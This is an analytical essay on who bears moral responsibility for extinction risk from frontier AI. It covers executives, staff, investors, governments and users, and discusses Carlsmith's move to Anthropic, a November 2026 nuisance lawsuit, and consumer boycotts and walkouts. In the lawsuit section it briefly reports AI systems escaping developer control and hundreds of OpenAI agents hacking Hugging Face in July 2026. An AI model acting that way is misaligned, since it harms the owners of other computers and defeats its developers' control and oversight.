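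The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the critics' case but joined Anthropic anyway. He left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, at the end of October 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks that Anthropic itself could cause the catastrophe and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on every living person, and he doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify it. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it anyway.

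Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can do alignment research on the newest models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for its industry and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by helping to speed up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. In a footnote he adds that he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things if they would cripple its business.

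Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on that judgement, which he calls "not a decisive crux". He thinks a person may work for a harmful institution if her own work there does good. In another footnote, he explains why this is risky. As a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing, so if it does harm, she should expect to do harm too. Her job can be an exception, but she has to examine her own case and correct for bias.

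In the same footnote, Carlsmith asks whether taking such a job is permissible even when the consequences are good. He doesn't try to settle the question, but he reports a "reasonably strong intuition" that it is right for at least some people he knows, and elsewhere gives Hubinger as an example. This will not persuade anyone who has the opposite intuition. Kutz's principle gives such a person some support, since a safety researcher at Anthropic intends to play her part in what the company does.

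Lepora and Goodin offer Carlsmith a better defence than his own. They hold that contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. On this view, he could be right to join and still owe the public an explanation. But the "only way" condition is hard to meet. A commenter on his post suggested that he could do more by working for an international treaty, and Carlsmith says much of his doubt is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

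It is also uncertain how much good Carlsmith's own job does. He gives some weight to the argument that better instructions would help little because the main danger comes from AI systems that ignore them. But he replies that a system that follows its instructions could still cause a catastrophe if they were badly written, and that the instructions also matter for other dangers, such as people misusing AI to seize power.

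Carlsmith and Ellen have similar views on safety-washing. Carlsmith worries that his move to Anthropic will lead people to trust the company more than they should, and he published his disagreements with it partly to prevent that. He and Anthropic also agreed that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there. This helps people who read him, but far more people will hear only that a philosopher who fears extinction has taken a job at Anthropic, and they may well find that reassuring.

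### The comparison with murder

Some critics of Anthropic say on internet forums that weighing good and bad effects is the wrong way to decide whether to build a system that might kill everyone. They compare building one to murder, and argue that even if several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may murder him first, not even by a method slightly less likely to work.

Defenders of a company like Anthropic reply that Bob normally lives if a would-be murderer holds back, whereas if one AI company holds back, another may build the system and everyone may die anyway. They agree that a company would be highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction, because it could remove the risk by stopping. But when several companies are racing, none of them can do that alone. On this view, a careful company should do whatever most reduces the total risk, as a surgeon does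 when she performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient.

The critics point out that a surgeon needs her patient's consent. They can also say that their example already includes the supposed difference, since other people are trying to kill Bob and it is still wrong to join them. The defenders need to show that a careful company makes the whole race safer, which is harder than showing that it is safer than its rivals.

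Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each have an independent 5% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). If a fourth company enters with a 2% risk, the total rises to 16%. Its entry makes people safer only if it leads the others to reduce their risk to below about 4.4% each. Research that rivals adopt, or regulation that binds them, might achieve this. But a fourth competitor might also make them hurry.

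The critics also favor a strict rule because people are bad at predicting consequences and find exceptions that suit them. For example, a general who is convinced that war is inevitable will never take responsibility for starting one. The defenders answer that rules against killing developed in situations where doing nothing usually turns out well, and that AI development may not be such a situation. They would not want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

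One of the strictest critics allowed that building such a system might be only "morally murky" if the company loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine, asked the public to shut down its industry, and lobbied seriously for that. Another participant compared this to asking for consent. Carlsmith has said some of these things about Anthropic, but he speaks only for himself.

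### Refusing when it saves nobody

A researcher who is certain that quitting would not delay her company by even a day may still not want to be one of the people who put humanity at risk of extinction. In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in lies, so that even if lies come into the world and rule it, they do so without his help.

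Kutz's account helps to explain why this isn't an empty gesture. The researcher will be among those who can say "we did it" unless she leaves before the work is done. Leaving changes what she has to answer for, even though it makes no one safer. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued in 1979 that someone can have good reason to dissociate herself from a corrupt group even when her protest will do no good.

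A researcher who can't bring herself to help endanger her neighbours is thinking about them, though it is natural to suspect that she cares more about keeping her hands clean than about anyone's safety. Bernard Williams, who defended George the chemist, took this suspicion seriously and discussed it under the name "moral self-indulgence". The complaint is fair when someone is mainly thinking about her own virtue.

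Refusing is harder to defend when other people suffer as a result. Williams imagined a traveller called Jim who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, although he denied that this was obvious. Integrity gave Jim a reason to refuse, but saving nineteen lives was probably a stronger reason to accept.

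A capabilities researcher whose replacement would do exactly the same work is not in Jim's position, because nobody else would be worse off if she refused. If the project is wrong, her only reason to stay is what the job does for her and her family. A safety researcher whose work really does reduce the danger is closer to Jim, because strangers would be worse off if she refused.

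## How is responsibility divided between companies, executives, staff and governments?

A junior engineer writes some of a model's training code, a safety team tests the result, an executive approves the release, investors pay for it, and a government allows all of this. If the model later does terrible harm, each can blame someone else. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

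Thompson thought we should judge officials one at a time, asking what each of them caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the two common answers, which are to blame whoever was in charge or to blame everyone in the organisation equally. The person in charge may have known nothing about the decision, and a clerk who protested does not deserve the same blame as the superior who overruled her.

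### Why blame doesn't shrink as more people take part

Blame for a joint wrong does not shrink for each person as more people take part. If two men together throw a stranger off a bridge, each has committed a murder, and a third man joining in would not make them any less guilty. If blame were a fixed total split equally among participants, a company with 1,000 people working on a dangerous model could halve everyone's blame by hiring 1,000 more. Nozick wrote in 1974 that responsibility is not like a bucket that empties as people take their shares from it.

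Unlike compensation, which has to add up to the loss, blame has no fixed total. If three factories poison a village well, the villagers can collect the price of a new well only once. Under joint and several liability, they can demand the full price from any one factory, which can then try to recover some of it from the others.

The size of a group can still matter indirectly. An engineer on a team of 1,000 may know less about the whole product than she would on a team of ten, and have less chance of stopping it. If so, she is less to blame, but only for those reasons. A founder who expanded the team from ten to 1,000 may be more to blame than before, because he made the project bigger.

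### When the company itself is to blame

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) treats a corporation as a collection of moral agents, not as a moral agent itself. On this view, "OpenAI is to blame" is shorthand for blaming some of the people at OpenAI.

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be responsible in its own right. It has what he called an internal decision structure, which is a chart of who reports to whom and rules for what counts as a company decision. He imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for her vote, such as hoping for a promotion. But if they vote to join, and follow the company's procedures and established policy in doing so, the company has joined the cartel for reasons of its own.

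Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand that choice and get evidence about it, and controls what it does. A frontier AI company appears to meet these conditions. It employs people to test its models for dangerous abilities, keeps written policies on how to respond to the results, and can hold a model back.

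A group's decision can also differ from what its members want. Suppose a company will release a model only if it is safe enough to use and secure enough that nobody can steal it. Three directors vote on each condition separately.

| Director | Is it safe enough? | Is it secure enough? | Would she release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
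| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the model is safe enough, and two think it is secure enough, so under its own rule the board releases it. But two of the three would have kept it back, because one doubts its safety and the other its security. If there were a third condition and each director doubted a different one, the board could release a model that none of them wanted to release.

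The directors could avoid this by voting only on the release itself. But for each condition, a majority would still think the model had met it, so the board would be breaking its own rule by holding the model back. List and Pettit conclude that a group sometimes can't stay consistent by simply following the majority of its members. Large companies run the same risk when they give each question to a different team and nobody has the job of asking whether the release is a good idea overall.

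Nobody on this board has obviously done wrong. Ana sincerely thought the model was ready, and Ben and Chloe voted honestly on both questions. But they can all see the result, and any of them could object to it or propose a better voting rule. The company made the bad decision, and the directors share responsibility for keeping a procedure that allows such decisions.

### Does blaming the company let people off?

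A company can't go to prison or feel ashamed. If a court fines it, the shareholders pay even if they knew nothing about the decision, and the executive who made it may already have left. Guilty people may therefore find it convenient to blame the company.

Holding only individuals responsible also has a serious drawback, because a company can escape blame by spreading a dangerous job so widely that nobody's own failure looks serious. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990, because English law then required prosecutors to show that at least one very senior person was personally guilty.

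A company and its executives can both be held responsible for the same wrong. In the 1970s the American supermarket chain Acme Markets pleaded guilty to keeping food in a rat-infested warehouse. A jury also convicted its president, John Park, and in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. Park was fined only $250, which suggests that when individuals escape serious punishment, the reason is more that penalties are weak than that companies can also be found guilty.

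### Ranking the people involved

Lima and Cha list five conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The usual criteria for comparing people inside an organisation include how much control someone has over the outcome, how much she knows about the danger, and how free she is to refuse. These three correspond roughly to conditions on Lima and Cha's list, and they also overlap with Lepora and Goodin's factors of complicity.

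The fourth criterion, how much someone benefits, differs from the others because benefiting does not in itself make someone blameworthy. A woman who inherits Google shares, for example, is not to blame for what Google did last year. But people who gain from a risk can better afford to help reduce it, and they have a motive to believe that it is small.

The ranks below, in which 1 means the most, are rough judgements about a typical American frontier company, not measurements.

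| Group | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Freedom to refuse | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Investors | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Senior researchers | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Board members | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Governments | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Junior staff | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 19 |

Executives rank near the top on all four criteria, though first on none. They decide how fast the company moves and what it releases, hear warnings from their own researchers, and hold many shares. Like senior researchers, they can resign without hardship, but they can also stay and refuse to go ahead. They usually reply that competition leaves them little choice.

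Adding up ranks is crude because it treats every criterion as equally important and every gap between neighbouring ranks as the same size. But without the benefit criterion, executives still come first and junior staff last. The order in between changes, with board members moving from fourth to second.

Formal control can also be weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had reached a deal to return. The employees had a great deal of control when they acted together, though each could have done almost nothing alone.

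The members of each group also differ widely. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns some Google shares is an investor, but she is in a different position from a firm that can ask Anthropic hard questions before investing billions of dollars in it. A junior engineer with savings and an American passport can quit more easily than a colleague on an H-1B work visa, who generally has 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

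Responsibility is hardest to divide when knowledge and control belong to different people. Senior researchers understand the danger best but usually can't stop a release. Governments could stop every company in their territory, but their officials understand the models less well. "It wasn't my decision" is a poor excuse for a researcher who could have warned officials and kept quiet, and "I didn't know" is a poor excuse for an official who never asked. A company that withholds information, as Anthropic did when it redacted data from METR's report, becomes partly responsible for what outsiders fail to understand.

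Governments don't train the models, and most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. But failing to prevent harm is more serious for someone whose job is prevention, such as a lifeguard or a regulator. The companies' leaders have warned of the danger publicly since 2023, so the American government can't plead ignorance. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. Governments are therefore less to blame than the companies for creating the danger, but they have at least as much responsibility for reducing it. The problem of many hands arises again inside the government, since each member of Congress has only one vote out of 535.

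### What AI risk experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists which groups should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own.

The panel came from 37 countries. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Nearly 80% were from Europe or North America. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

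The 24 risks came from a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They include discrimination, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks, competition between AI developers, and AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility for a risk as a combination of an obligation to lead efforts against it, the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence over the harm. Experts gave each group a single score from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose models had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. People whom AI affects indirectly, such as employees and members of the public, had a median of 2 or 3 on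 most risks.

Those people scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, while developers typically scored 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues see this as an incentive problem, because the people best able to reduce the danger are not the most exposed to it. Aviation and medicine have the same imbalance, but regulators, courts and mandatory standards put pressure on manufacturers in those fields.

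Extinction is a special case because developers would be as vulnerable to it as everyone else. Extinction was not one of the 24 risks, although some of them could lead to it. The experts scored developers as a single group, so their answers don't help divide responsibility between a chief executive and an engineer.

The single score does not show which meaning of responsibility an expert had in mind. An expert might give a regulator 5 because protecting the public is its job, and a developer 5 because it creates the danger. AI specialists are well placed to judge who causes a risk and who has the skills to reduce it, but they have no special authority on who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreement about responsibility is "largely normative", so more data would not settle it. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because experts who see one another's ratings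 may move their own towards the average, even when the ratings are anonymous.

The study is therefore decent evidence that developers and governments are best placed to act, but weak evidence about who deserves blame. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many bodies share responsibility, none of them may take it. Developers under competitive pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules, and then both of the groups that the experts rely on most could fail.

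### The lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The nonprofit groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. A typical public nuisance is a factory that pollutes a whole town's air. The plaintiffs argue that AI systems escaping their developers' control endanger public health and interfere with property, including other people's computers.

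A private plaintiff under this law must show a loss of money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverting resources in this way can meet that requirement.

The plaintiffs' harder problem is that the worst harm hasn't happened. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually want proof that the harm is likely, and even a 25% chance of disaster may not satisfy them. The plaintiffs therefore also rely on past incidents, such as the July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These are much easier to prove than a future extinction, so the case may depend more on them than on the claim that AI could kill everyone.

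The companies might say that nobody told the agents to attack. Lima and Cha discuss the worry that an AI system which learns and acts by itself could break the chain of causation between its developer and the harm, leaving no one responsible. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars developers from claiming in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

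### Staff statements as evidence

Knowledge can matter in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The nonprofits make a similar accusation in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*: "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems."

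Common Dreams reports that they support it by citing the companies' executives, current and former employees, and staff who resigned in protest. One of them, David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, warned in October that the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear power station meltdown.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. CBS News cites Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he made it in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei's more recent estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" isn't an estimate of extinction. A researcher's warning may also be harder to use than a chief executive's, because in California a statement generally counts as the company's own only if the speaker had authority to speak for it. A post in a personal capacity, like the one by Samuel Marks, might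 not count.

On 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs cite this filing. It is better evidence of what the company believes than any employee's opinion, because companies produce such filings through their own formal procedures, and by French's test this makes the warning Anthropic's own.

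### The order the plaintiffs want

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction banning each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best current one. They also want to stop the companies from using AI to build more advanced models autonomously, according to Sostav's *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, a Russian report based on coverage by the trade publication MediaPost. A judge may hesitate to issue an order with such large economic effects when Congress has not acted.

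Meta declined to comment when the suit was filed, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of mid-November 2026 there were no reports of a ruling. OpenAI might respond as it did to an earlier case, in which Florida asked a court in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times, a spokesperson said the company had already paused training its most capable models, and that policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause shows that a frontier company can stop when it decides to, which makes it harder for OpenAI to deny that it has the control List and Pettit require.

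The plaintiffs named no employees as defendants. Their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, gives no reason, but several seem likely. The Unfair Competition Law concerns business practices, and a company can end a practice that no single engineer could. An injunction against a company also generally binds the employees who know about it, so the plaintiffs don't need to sue them separately. And because the plaintiffs want to prevent a disaster rather than punish anyone for one, they don't have to work out how much each person is to blame.

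Suing staff would also have damaged the case. Much of the evidence that the companies know about the danger comes from employees who spoke about it, and fewer would speak if an honest warning could get them sued.

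## What responsibility do users and other tech workers bear?

OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), that is 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. Users don't train OpenAI's models, but without them the company would have less money for training. It also depends on investors, chip designers and the people who run data centres. If premise 5 covers everyone who contributes to the risk, it covers a large part of humanity.

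### Who keeps the frontier companies going?

Some outsiders contribute directly to training. Frontier companies train their models on huge numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs many of these chips, and the companies often rent them from cloud providers such as Oracle or Microsoft. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and both Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer.

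Investors pay for much of AI development. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in late 2026. People who bought shares in that offering gave Anthropic money to spend, while someone who bought them a week later paid another investor and helped Anthropic only slightly, by supporting the share price.

Other people only use the finished models, which doesn't in itself make the next model more capable. But a teacher who asks ChatGPT for quiz questions helps pay for training through her subscription, and OpenAI may train on her conversations unless she opts out. People who run a free, downloadable model on their own computers come closest to only using it, because they pay the developer nothing.

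| Contributor | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|
| Engineer who designs AI chips | Direct, because better chips let companies train more capable models |
| Cloud worker | Direct if she runs the machines that train models, slight if she looks after ordinary business servers |
| Investor who buys new shares | Direct, because the company can spend the money on chips and researchers |
| Firm that builds products on a model | Indirect, through fees that can run to millions of dollars |
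| Subscriber | Indirect, through a small fee and perhaps her conversations |
| Free user | Slight, through advertising and perhaps her conversations |

### What a $20 subscription pays for

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at just over $20 billion, so one subscription was about one part in 83 million of the total. By the end of November 2026, annualised revenue was $50 billion, and the same subscription was one part in 208 million.

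The newer figure comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. It also isn't a year's actual income, because OpenAI adds a yearly projection of recent usage to its revenue from active subscriptions. At the third-quarter rate of $10 billion, revenue would be $40 billion a year, and the subscription would be one part in 167 million of that.

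Any of these fractions may seem negligible only because of Glover's size illusion. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the company raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. If we divided those deaths among one year's customers in proportion to what they paid, a subscriber's share would be 0.38 of a death (80 million × $240 ÷ $50 billion). Subscribing would then kill a stranger every two and a half years or so on average, and hardly anyone should subscribe.

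The real effect is probably much smaller. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. A dangerous system would also take many years of spending to build, and if the risk is divided among five such years, the subscriber's share falls to about 0.04 of a death. Some of her fee only pays for answering her questions, and investors might replace the rest if she cancelled.

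Her fee could also matter more because of how investors value AI companies. These companies cite growth in annualised revenue to justify their spending and valuations, and OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualised revenue. Losing a customer may therefore hurt the company more by reducing investors' confidence than through the lost fees.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so donating $240, the price of the subscription, would save about 0.05 of a life. On the invented figures above, that donation would do about as much good as subscribing does harm. Someone who counts only effects should also include what the subscriber gains from ChatGPT, and may well conclude that subscribing is acceptable.

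If responsibility depends on participation, the size of a subscriber's fee matters less than what she is taking part in. Kutz would ask whether she intends to do her part in a shared project. A capabilities researcher does, but a subscriber may only want help with her emails, and buying cheese from a shop doesn't make anyone an author of the shop's plans. Lawson's broader test might include a subscriber who has read Hubinger's warning, since she knows what her money supports. An investor who backs OpenAI because she wants it to reach superintelligence first more clearly participates on either test.

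### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discussed a similar problem in a 2005 paper about climate change. He imagined going for a drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He thought climate change was a serious problem, but he couldn't find a moral principle that made the drive wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the obvious principle, that we shouldn't harm others, doesn't rule out a Sunday drive. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which would be just as bad if the driver stayed at home. He accepted that an act like this can sometimes still be a cause. If it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger inside, and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in helps to cause the passenger's death. In his view, that is because the sixth person intends harm and is doing something unusual,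 neither of which is true of a Sunday driver. He concluded that individuals should press governments for better laws but may keep driving for pleasure in the meantime.

Several philosophers replied that the drive does cause harm, at least on average. Avram Hiller estimated in 2011 that its expected harm is comparable to ruining someone's afternoon. That year, John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. Kagan's reasoning about thresholds supports this approach, since a small chance of a large harm still counts. Marion Hourdequin objected on different grounds in 2010, arguing that people who campaign against emissions while polluting for fun lack integrity, because their private choices conflict with their public commitments.

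A ChatGPT subscriber resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's Sunday driver in some ways. She intends no harm, millions of others also subscribe, and nobody would notice if she alone stopped. An engineer who designs AI chips is harder to excuse under Sinnott-Armstrong's test, because very few people do that work.

But a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it, without anyone making a further decision. A subscription adds to extinction risk only if a company chooses to spend the money on more dangerous models, and the people who make that choice are more to blame than the customer. A subscriber may also have more influence than a driver, because a company can change its policy when customers leave.

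### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young agreed that blame is often the wrong response to harms with many contributors. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat near her job, and then can't raise the deposit for one further away. Everyone she deals with obeys the law, and some are kind to her, but she still faces homelessness.

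Young thought that people whose ordinary actions sustain an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it. Under this "social connection model", a landlord or tenant who follows the rules need not feel guilty about Sandy, but should make some effort to work with others to change them. This responsibility is forward-looking, and Young reserved blame for people who had done something specifically wrong.

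How much a person should do depends on her power over the structure, how much she gains from it (her privilege), her interest in changing it, and her collective ability, which means her access to a group that can act together. Young didn't write about AI, but billions of people face a risk from it that they had no say in, and many of them help to finance it. Everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction, so the other three criteria do most to distinguish these people:

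| Person | Power | Privilege | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | Very little alone | Convenience, and perhaps an advantage at work | Weak, unless she belongs to a union, university or campaign |
| Chip engineer | Some, because few companies can design such chips | High pay and often shares | Strong, if colleagues who are hard to replace act together |
| Cloud worker | Little alone, though she may know what customers are doing | Good pay | Moderate, because she has many colleagues but her employer can dismiss organisers |

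A user might reasonably write to her representative or join a campaign. A chip engineer owes more, and could help develop ways for governments to monitor how companies use large numbers of chips. Without such monitoring, it would be hard to check whether a rival was keeping to a pause.

Cloud workers have already organised over other issues, including how customers use the servers they run. Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid in October 2024 to oppose the company's business with Israel. According to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, those who join its protests can more or less expect to lose their jobs. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. It is hard to know how much the protests contributed to that decision.

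In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that a person who never acts on a duty should eventually be open to blame. Her objection is persuasive, but an inactive user's fault would be closer to that of a citizen who never votes than to recklessness about extinction. Young's model also shouldn't excuse the companies, because a few executives have more control over frontier AI than any single landlord has over a housing market.

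### The boycotts of 2026

Activists started the QuitGPT campaign after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. They later added OpenAI's deals with federal agencies to their complaints, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Ethical Consumer quotes the organisers as "gravely concerned" that AI companies are contributing to authoritarianism in the United States. None of these complaints was about extinction, though by June organisers were also citing OpenAI's power and its ambitions for the future (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

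The organisers' figures are hard to check. They first claimed 17,000 pledges. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in late February, they claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) explains that this included people who had only shared boycott messages. *Raving Against the Machine* later put the number of cancelled subscriptions above four million. At $20 a month each, four million cancellations would cost OpenAI $960 million a year, or about 2% of its latest annualised revenue.

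The best independent evidence comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT in the United States rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. But the number of daily American users was only 2% lower than the week before. Lee attributes the reaction to the Pentagon deal and doesn't mention QuitGPT, so we can't tell from these figures how much the campaign added.

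Altman responded to the backlash by admitting that OpenAI had rushed the deal and saying he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. But many people switched to Claude, which topped the American App Store that weekend. A boycott that moves customers from one frontier company to another can punish a particular decision, but it does little to slow the race.

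A boycott of every frontier company would avoid this problem. The day after Coxon's thread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) says he isn't very worried about extinction, because he thinks humans are too resilient and widely dispersed for machines to kill them all. He fears lesser catastrophes, such as AI-generated pathogens, and would end the boycott if the companies made their systems trustworthy.

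It isn't clear whether people who use ChatGPT for free should join the boycott. A Guardian opinion piece, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), urges them to delete the app because their conversations "still feed the machine". A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that leaving might help OpenAI, since it would no longer have to pay for answering them. OpenAI's advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or less than $3 for each free user. If answering a free user's questions costs more than that, OpenAI saves money when that user leaves, though it also has one fewer user to report to investors.

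### The walkout of 20 October

On 20 October 2026 activists rallied in about 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised the rallies, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reports that the activists wanted companies to pause new development until the public had more say in how people use AI, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections.

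Extinction was more prominent in the walkout than in QuitGPT. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Hubinger and Coxon, then adds concerns about job losses, surveillance and climate damage. Many local protesters focused on these more immediate concerns. Students at Florida A&M talked about surveillance, while an organiser in Denver called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

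Nobody seems to have published a national head count. KQED reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at SUNY Purchase, a college north of New York City. If those sites were typical, the total was one or two thousand, but larger rallies elsewhere could make it much higher. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to Central Park in 1982.

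The protest was still closer to what Young had in mind than a boycott, because the protesters were asking Congress to change the rules for every company. A student who joined them was doing something about the risk even if she used ChatGPT herself.

### Why ordinary users bear little blame

Users have little control over frontier training, and most have no special knowledge of the danger. In the Delphi study, specialists rated members of the public as much less responsible than developers. Users can also reasonably assume that a legal product from a famous company won't contribute to human extinction, just as airline passengers trust the engines without inspecting them. Warnings in the news weaken that excuse, but they don't give users the expertise to judge a dispute that divides AI researchers.

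She can't avoid AI completely, either. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article syndicated from a marketing firm, points out that AI is already built into search engines, email, banking and maps. Many employees have to use it at work, and a person who needs a chatbot to keep her job has a much better excuse than an executive who needs to beat a competitor.

Blaming users can also distract from the people with more power. In the 2000s the oil company BP promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, and critics accused it of shifting responsibility for climate change onto its customers. AI companies could do the same by treating every subscription as a vote for faster development.

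Large customers have less of an excuse, because the officials who negotiate their contracts can demand evidence of safety testing before they sign. No student with a $20 subscription can do that. California State University renewed its contract with OpenAI for three years at a cost of $39 million, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026). That is $13 million a year, or the price of about 54,000 ordinary subscriptions at $20 a month. A few dozen students at San Diego State marched against the contract on the day of the walkout. In an earlier survey, most students said they used ChatGPT, though the vast majority of those used the free version.

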